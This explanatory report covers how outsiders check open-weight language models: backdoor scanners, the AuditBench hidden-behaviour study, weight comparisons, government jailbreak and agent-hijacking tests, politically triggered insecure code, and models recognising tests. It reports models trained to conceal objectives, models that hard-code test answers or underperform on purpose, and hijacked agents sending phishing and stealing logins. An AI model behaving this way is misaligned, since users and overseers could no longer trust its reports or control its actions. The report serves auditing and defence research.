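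*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied these tools to models with a known, harmless backdoor. A fixed Latin-sounding phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue in German. In one set of runs on a model with 8 billion weights, the best features recognised the French and German triggers equally well, scoring 0.946 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Steering with the best French feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, but the best German figure was 7%. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too little German. They also found many features that responded reliably to a trigger but made no difference when removed. A feature that detects a trigger is therefore not necessarily the part of the model that causes the behaviour.

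In these experiments the researchers knew the trigger from the start. In August 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working out the trigger from a model's internals when they knew what the backdoor would make it do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Can examiners find a behaviour that nobody has described to them?

A real examiner often knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could work without this knowledge. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its answers earned rewards, trained it further to conceal this objective, and gave it to four teams who did not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. It also mentions another exercise in which black-box access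 was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

Four teams are too few to settle which techniques or kinds of access matter most, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built many more models for it to investigate. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including always flattering the user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to disclose it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

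The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each of 13 sets of tools. The basic set was ordinary chat. Three further tools changed how the model produced text:

- Text completion gives the model a piece of raw text to continue, with no conversation around it.
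- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply.
- Prefilling fixes the first words of the reply and leaves the model to carry on.

In the automated versions of these tools, another AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results to the agent.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
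| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools, then, worked without access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which use those internals, helped with some models and hurt with others. On the easiest group, trained on invented documents and with the weaker training against disclosure, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When the training against disclosure was stronger, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

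White-box tools can help an agent identify a model's behaviour, but simpler methods can match or outperform them. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs when it used a sparse autoencoder, which led it to features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 with automated text completion, and in 15 with automated prefilling. No white-box tool helped the agent identify another model's tendency to praise Anthropic's staff, but user sampling did, because the model kept generating users who said they worked there.

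The agent often failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent still asked general questions and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

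The models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure were the hardest. Success on them averaged 22.2%. Nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Any real model trained to hide something may well resemble this group more than the easy one.

The scoring was also generous. An examiner without the answer key would have ten suspicions, at least some of them wrong, and no way to tell which. Because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the results do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

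### Do the best black-box tools need open weights?

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs. But these tools need control over the exact text that enters the model, including the hidden markers that separate speakers' turns. The benchmark's ordinary chat access, which is similar to what most commercial services offer, does not include this control. Anyone who holds the weights has it, while customers of a closed service have it only as far as the provider allows. Open weights can therefore help even an examiner who does not look at the model's activations.

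It is harder to say how much the three tools help. Without automation, they did no better than chat, so the extra control was not enough by itself. The benchmark did not include an equally automated version of plain chat, so some of the gain with automation may come from trying a hundred prompts at a time rather than from the kind of prompt.

Later work suggests that white-box tools' poor results had much to do with how people were using them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of extra weights that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. With this tool, the same kind of agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool in that comparison. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) revisits steering towards honesty, with better example data and a more careful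 way of applying it. On the models that had learned from invented documents, the agent's success rate rose from 35–39% with the original tool to 83–91%. These models were the easier half of the benchmark, but the improvement is large, and it required access to the activations.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models behaved as described, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of the situations designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The study then tried a method that retrains a small part of a suspect model, and it worked on all seven. Some failures in other studies may come from models whose hidden behaviour was faint or unreliable to begin with.

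### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is harder to detect than a general tendency to flatter, because it doesn't affect the model's behavior until the trigger appears. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger without prior knowledge of the trigger or what it sets off. The scanner relies on the finding that a model with a backdoor tends to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

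1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings. Models with a backdoor often reproduce the poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It tries each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and how far the output departs from the normal reply.
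4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. This is impressive for a method that starts with only the model's files. However, the 41 models varied less than one might expect, because they all had the same trigger and the same fixed sentence. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point.

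Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The rate matters to a site that wants to scan every model it hosts. If 20 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a scanner that finds 88% of them and flags 1% of the clean models would report about 18 real backdoors and 100 false ones. The scanner does name a phrase, so a person can test each report by typing the phrase in and seeing how the model responds.

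Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested its central premise on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples used to create it. Their backdoors mostly respond to meaning. One is triggered by expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter, which people can word in many ways, so the model has no single phrase to repeat.

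In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tell the examiner which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but provide no training data or clean model for comparison. They planted backdoors in about 800 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The most successful method added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

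Those figures overstate the method's success, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the candidates. Some of the first-place rankings are also uninformative. In one model, 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so a high rank didn't show which token somebody had planted. More sophisticated searches, which use the weights to calculate how to improve a candidate phrase, never found the trigger but kept finding other phrases that broke the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues point out that these phrases are still a useful warning, since a model that misbehaves so easily is suspicious whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

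A sweep of that size takes about 3.6 million prompts, which someone with the weights can run without asking a provider or paying for each one. But trying a list of tokens won't expose a backdoor triggered by a subject of conversation. One of the planted backdoors, for example, makes a model write negatively about a named person whenever that person comes up. Most searches for suspicious phrases would miss a similar slant against Northgate's main competitor, and the model's replies to Leila might look normal.

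### Comparing a suspect with the model it came from

Many models on sharing sites are adaptations of a well-known original, and an examiner who has both can compare them. In the toy example, suppose the original network computed max(0, x) and the suspect network computes f(x). Subtracting the original from the suspect leaves −50 · max(0, x − 100), which is the whole change. For language models, the difference is another enormous table of numbers, but an examiner looking for a recent addition no longer has to understand the rest of the model.

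Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, turns this idea into a method that never runs the suspect. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. Adaptations of the same original tend to amplify the same tokens, including perfectly innocent adaptations, so the raw scores are of little use. Khilar therefore trains a few clean variants and asks how unusual each token's score is compared with theirs:

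z = (score in the suspect − average score among clean variants) ÷ standard deviation among clean variants

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger", and "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. He tried three backdoors both with and without the comparison to clean variants, and the method failed on all three without it.

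Even then, the method had detected a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a Chinese open-weight model with 4 billion weights. Some methods compare weights, others activations on ordinary text, and others the probabilities of the next word. To interpret weights and activations, the researchers used a lens, which translates directions inside the model into a ranked list of words. For a model trained to bring whales into every conversation, a good method would put "whale" near the top of the list.

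The best method compared weights and listed a telling word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real examiner would have to notice it among many irrelevant words. Every method also failed on some version of a backdoor. Methods that compared weights failed in different cases from those that compared activations, so Northgate would be wise to use more than one method.

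Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrases, but with normal answers. One method that appeared to find the trigger ranked it just as highly in the controls. The method had detected that the phrase was in the training data, which is not evidence of a backdoor. Without such controls, researchers could easily have counted these cases as successes.

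Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the suspect model's exact original. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary text. Since that text is very unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of varied prompts and look for the groups where the two still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books stood out by about six standard deviations, even though they lacked the obsessive tone needed to set it off. This would give an examiner a good idea of where to look next. The method helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics.

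All these comparisons assume that some earlier or similar model is trustworthy. They are useful to Northgate if it has downloaded a stranger's adaptation of a famous model, because it can compare the two to find out what the stranger changed. But if it has downloaded the developer's own release, any earlier version comes from the same developer, who could have put the behaviour there too.

### Larger models and behaviours that nobody planted

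The results for backdoors come mostly from small models.

| Study | Largest model, in billions of weights | What the examiner needs besides the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 0.5 | The original model and several clean variants |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | 4 | The original model |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | 9 | A similar model that is clean |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 14 | Nothing |
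| Hughes and colleagues | 70 | The behaviour to look for, and a list of candidates that includes the trigger |

Leading open-weight models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and methods that work on small models may not work at that size. Khilar cites an earlier detector that classified models as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. It was perfect for models with 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 for those with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

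In nearly all these studies, researchers also planted the behaviour themselves, usually with a short burst of extra training. They have to, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. But such training changes a part of the model that is small and fairly easy to interpret, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A fault that developed gradually over months of ordinary training may be more widely spread and harder to see. Haselhorst and colleagues did examine two Chinese models for political censorship that they had not planted. The signal was much weaker than for any of their backdoors, and they could not tell from it whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

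The training data can supply the trigger that these methods lack. The data for Apertus, a fully open Swiss family of models, includes two copies each of 50 conversations that link a trigger to replies in German. An examiner who finds these conversations can test the trigger directly. When Antoun and colleagues tried it in early tests, the released models did not respond reliably, probably because there were too few examples for them to learn the link.

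When an examiner has only a model's weights, a scan that finds a working backdoor trigger is strong evidence against the model, but a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence in its favour. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their method is "not a proof of absence". Better tools will not remove every limit, because cryptographers have proved that a backdoor in some kinds of neural network can be undetectable in practice, even to an examiner who has all the weights.

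## What can be learned by running an open-weight model and testing it?

Northgate can also test its model by asking it questions and checking the answers. Customers of a closed service can do the same, so open weights help here only if they let outsiders run better tests or give people more reason to believe the results.

### A copy that stays the same

Suppose Northgate asks its assistant 500 questions about loan fees in March and finds 12 wrong answers. In June it can ask the same model file the same questions. If the score has changed by more than chance would explain, the cause must be something the bank did, such as rewriting the system prompt. The bank can also send its questions to a university, which can download the model, compare hashes to confirm it has the same file, and try to reproduce the result. If the university finds a problem and the developer withdraws the model, anyone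 with a copy can still check the finding.

Testers of a hosted model have no such guarantee. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to an earlier version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The testers had found the fault without the weights, and the rollback benefited users. But outsiders could no longer run the faulty version to learn how bad it had been or what triggered its behavior.

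Outsiders can usually test a downloaded model and publish the results without asking permission. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to spare good-faith testers from legal action, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder tests of their safeguards.

### Checking a developer's claims

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's own figures suggested it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

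CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result, so DeepSeek had not necessarily misreported anything. The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on the science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

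CAISI could keep its private test questions from DeepSeek by running V4 Pro on computers it controlled. Someone with access to DeepSeek's service could have run the same tests, but only by sending DeepSeek the questions. Testers of closed models have to send their questions to a service and rely on the provider not to keep them.

Two testers can also compare results on the same release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, was close to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately reached the same conclusion on its narrower hacking tasks.

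### How easily do attackers get round the safeguards?

CAISI's best-known results come from September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

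CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model does not refuse it. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These attacks consist only of text, so testers could have tried them through a service. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the closed American models through a service, with their developers' filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 without added filters. This comparison is fair for a bank choosing between a commercial service and a model it would host without filters. It does not show how the models themselves compare, because some of the difference may come from the filters.

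CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The agency has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In *the demonization of deepseek*, the software developer Eric Hartford dismissed the DeepSeek evaluation as industrial policy.

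That charge is less convincing because some of the agency's later findings were unwelcome to American companies. For example, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A sceptic can also download the DeepSeek models and repeat any test that CAISI has published. The private tests are harder for critics to check, because they are kept secret to stay out of developers' training data.

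### Is a behaviour in the weights or in the service?

Users of DeepSeek's website noticed early in 2025 that its R1 model avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They could not tell from the website alone whether DeepSeek had trained the model to do this or had added a filter to the website. A bank planning to run its own copy of the model would need to know, because its copy would include the effects of any such training but not the website's filter.

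Testers without access to the weights can examine how a refusal is worded or delivered for clues about its source. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned replies and refusals that a model composes itself. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors, and Gemini's website did so more often because of its safety filters. A refusal that the model composed is not necessarily censorship, since some models could not identify the politician in question. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls the boundary between the model and outside filters "empirically opaque".

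Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists when people run the model privately. They took 96 categories of sensitive subject from articles censored on the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and another AI model. They discarded questions that any of three comparison models flagged as unsafe, then kept the ones R1 censored, about 10,030 English prompts. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising or defending China's position on 97.3% of these prompts, and refused outright on the rest.

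The comparison models were an important control. An OpenAI model refused about 83% of an earlier collection of prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many asked for something harmful, so refusals of those prompts were weaker evidence of censorship than they had seemed. Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so their figures describe what its censorship looks like, not how often an ordinary user would meet it. One of them belongs to GFW Report, which studies Chinese internet censorship and so has an interest in the subject.

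CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. How often testers find this slant depends on the language they use. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a tester using only English would have missed most of the problem.

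### Politics in computer code

The security company CrowdStrike looked for political effects in the code R1 writes, where nobody would expect them and they would be harder to recognise than in an answer about Taiwan. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each under 121 different system prompts. The prompts told the model whom it was working for, such as a bank or a hospital, and sometimes added a political detail such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". None of this had any bearing on the task. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 answers, and had another AI model judge how secure the code was.

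With no added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives 16% for one of the Western open models in the study. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is a rise of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50% relative to the starting rate.

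Each system prompt produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet result reflects only about 20 extra vulnerable answers. If all the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. With 120 prompts compared against the plain one, chance should produce three or four such gaps, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. The finding is more believable because the significant results involved subjects such as Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Chance results would probably have been scattered among the hospitals and car makers as well.

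The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. But random mistakes tend to hide a real difference and are unlikely to create a false one.

CrowdStrike could have measured the same rates through DeepSeek's service, but a filter or hidden instruction added by the service might have caused them. The researchers ran the raw weights to rule that out. This mattered most for R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong, which happened in 45% of cases. The model's recorded reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but its final answer was a one-line apology. Since no outside filter was present, the model must have learned this behaviour in training.

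It is less clear why the code got worse. CrowdStrike thinks it is unlikely that anyone deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the party's views taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this also affected its programming. CrowdStrike had the weights but did not establish whether this guess is right.

CrowdStrike sells security products and gains from publicity about threats. It also did not name the Western models, and it published the added phrases but not the 50 tasks. Critics can therefore run a similar experiment on R1 but cannot repeat the original exactly.

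### What a thousand clean tests prove

The tests so far found something. Northgate would prefer to find nothing, and it needs to know how much comfort to take from that.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries n cases chosen independently and at random from those uses. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that the tester cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

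(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 1,000 tests without failing may still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests one time in 20, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

| Tests, all clean | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
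| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Open weights make it easier to run many tests, but a person or a program also has to mark the answers. A judge that is wrong about 9% of the time would make around 900 mistakes in 10,000 answers, far too many to confirm a failure rate of 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. Running many tests is most useful for failures that software can recognise with certainty, such as quoting a fee that differs from the one in a bank's database.

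The formula also depends on the test cases resembling real use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found an example by accident. Eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 ordinary questions about company reports, or 0.08%, while the other models refused none. If the refusals had been spread randomly, a tester with 1,000 questions would have had a 47% chance of seeing none. But 15 of them came from three DeepSeek models that all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. An analyst who followed that company would constantly run into refusals that one who followed American retailers might never see.

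The study accessed the models through online services, so the refusals may have come from filters that a private copy would lack. It warns that a refusal rate applies only to the exact service tested.

Backdoors are the extreme case, because a million conversations without a problem don't rule out a trigger that no ordinary customer would type. Attackers also choose their inputs carefully. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used a program that kept adapting its attacks to the model, and some of these succeeded, although GLM-5.2 took more attempts to hijack than the other open-weight models. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to hijacking.

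### Different prompts and new tools

A test result applies to a model in a particular setup, and customers seldom use the same setup as the tester. In CrowdStrike's study, a few words in the system prompt changed how secure R1's code was. Instructions can also affect ability. CAISI used a prompt that GLM-5.2's developer recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Giving a model tools can affect its refusals even more. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. When CAISI ran it as an agent with tools and asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's software, it refused none of the ten tasks. Those tasks did not state a malicious purpose, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a tester who only asked questions would have overestimated the safeguards.

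Northgate can address some of this by testing the assistant in the form its customers will use, with Northgate's system prompt and database. If Northgate later lets the assistant change repayment dates as well as answer questions, it should treat the earlier results as evidence about a different product.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can pick up signs that a conversation is a test, such as an artificial scenario or an exam-like format. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose authors include British government researchers, points out that this can skew test results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual because it detects a test, or worse because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

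Researchers have studied this ability in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' ability to detect tests grew predictably with their size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. In all six, some layers distinguished between being tested and being in real use.

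That finding required access to the weights, because a model can register that it is being tested without mentioning it. But an internal distinction between tests and other use does not prove that the model acts on it, and may partly reflect the layout of test questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

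If a model can recognise a test, its answers there are not a reliable guide to its answers in real use. More tests of the same kind do not help, since the model may recognise all of them. A tester with the weights can check for the internal signal that the model has recognised a test, try to suppress it, and see whether the answers change. Making the questions look more like real ones does not require the weights. Northgate could do this well, because it has thousands of real customer questions it could use after removing personal details.

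### How many released models do outsiders test?

The right to test a model produces evidence only if someone tests it. There seems to be no good count of thoroughly tested models, and the partial counts are low. Between September 2025 and December 2026, CAISI published evaluations of at least seven Chinese open-weight models, the most recent on NIST's list being GLM-5.3. It also tested an American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for comparison. Casper and colleagues write that model-sharing sites may receive thousands of new models a day, and they describe testing at that scale as an unsolved problem. Test results for a well-known model may also not apply to adapted versions of it.

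Developers' own documentation often leaves out safety tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to cause harm, and OpenAI ran those tests itself. The other developers may have done such tests without reporting them. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's figures were the first that many buyers could have seen.

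Public testing also depends on politics. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. An executive order that month had called for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of advanced models. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked the administration to let the agency keep publishing where possible. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks later. If it stopped publishing, other people could still download and test the same models, but they would not have its private benchmarks, and few could afford to run so many tests.

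## Can users check that the model they run is the one that was described?

Suppose Northgate chooses a fully open model, and a consultant reads the published training data and code and finds nothing wrong. That finding is useful only if the data and code produced the weights in Northgate's file, and it is useful to Leila only if the bank's website also runs that file. Outsiders can check what a website runs much more easily than they can check where the weights came from.

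### Why open models are harder to check than open software

Zingg and colleagues argue that people wrongly expect open models to earn trust the way open-source software does. They name four differences, two of which concern checking.

Large language models have no equivalent of a reproducible build, because retraining one is very expensive and would give different weights anyway.

Models are also harder to inspect than code. Nobody can understand a model just by reading its weights, and the training data is too vast for anyone to examine in enough depth. An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents, which don't have to contain the harmful text word for word. If an outsider finds such a document, that doesn't prove the developer planted it, because developers collect text from the web, where anyone could have put it.

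The other two differences matter once someone finds a fault. Developers have no quick, reliable way to repair a released model, and the people it harms are often not the ones running it.

Zingg and colleagues compare what users must take on trust in each case.

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must take on trust | The service runs the advertised model, the developer trained it safely and hid nothing in it, and updates won't change its behaviour | The published data and code produced the weights, the data hides no backdoor, and any other models that wrote training data were sound | Little in principle. In practice, that enough people reviewed the code and that the build tools are sound |
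| What the user can check | Only its answers | File hashes, code, data, internal activations, and small portions of the training | File hashes, code, reproducible builds, and sometimes formal proofs |
| What a dishonest developer must do | Keep the answers looking normal and pass any required audits | Also hide the change from people who inspect the data, code and weights | Make malicious code look harmless, or hide it in the build tools |

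They conclude that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer. They also warn regulators that an audit may examine published data and code that the developer never used, in which case official approval would mislead people.

Some people reply that publication keeps developers honest even if few outsiders check. Zingg and colleagues doubt this, because a developer who is unlikely to get caught has little to fear. That may underrate the risk from insiders, since any employee who knows about the secret part of the data can expose a false account of it. But users cannot count on an employee doing so. The table supports the main conclusion that openness reduces how much users must take on trust, but they must still trust that the weights were trained on the data described.

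### Why retraining gives different weights

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In the common 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Training a language model involves a huge number of long sums. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most of this work, splits each sum among thousands of small units and combines their results in an order that depends on the chip. The totals from two types of GPU therefore often differ in the last digits. The training program uses these totals to adjust the weights, so the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the difference grows as training continues.

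*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training with the same software and random seed produced identical models when repeated on the same type of Nvidia GPU, but different models across the three types tested. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of such differences. When computing a × b + c, some chips round once and others twice. Some chips treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips.

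Two honestly trained copies of a model may perform equally well overall even if their weights differ slightly. But changing a single digit in a file gives it a completely different hash, so mismatched hashes are no evidence of cheating. A looser comparison that allowed small differences might also allow a small malicious change.

More disclosure does not solve this problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that even if a developer released all 17 components required for the top grade in one openness scheme, a user still could not be sure of rebuilding identical weights. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) treats openness and reproducibility as separate questions. A company could let a partner reproduce its secret training recipe without publishing anything.

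### Four ways to prove how a developer trained a model

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the reproducible build.

| Method | What a successful check is meant to show | Main cost | Whom or what the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The developer's log records real training on the stated data | Storing many copies of the weights | The checker, and that the developer did not exploit the margin of error |
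| Verifiable training | The stated data and code produced exactly these weights | Slower training, and auditors who repeat it | At least one honest auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The same, without revealing the data or weights | A very long computation to produce the proof | The cryptography |
| Attested training | A particular program turned particular data into these weights | Special hardware | The makers of the chips |

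*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check training that a developer paid others to do. Whoever trains the model saves its weights at regular intervals and records the training examples used between saves.

1. The checker picks two consecutive saves.
2. Starting from the earlier one, the checker repeats the training with the recorded examples.
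3. The checker accepts the log if the result is within a set distance of the later save.

Because of rounding, the checker has to allow some distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones. To save effort, it examines only the steps that changed the weights most. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone with only the final weights could forge a log that passes, using much less computation than honest training. One weakness is that a forger can influence which steps the checker examines. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better understanding of how training works. Donaghy and colleagues add that approximate checks like this could miss a backdoor, since a few training examples are enough to plant one.

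Srivastava and colleagues' version of verifiable training needs no margin of error. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally, two chips still get results on either side of a rounding boundary. If they round to one decimal place, for example, 0.2499 becomes 0.2 and 0.2501 becomes 0.3. The trainer records which way it rounded in such close cases, and an auditor who repeats the training copies those choices. If the trainer was honest, the auditor should get exactly the same weights.

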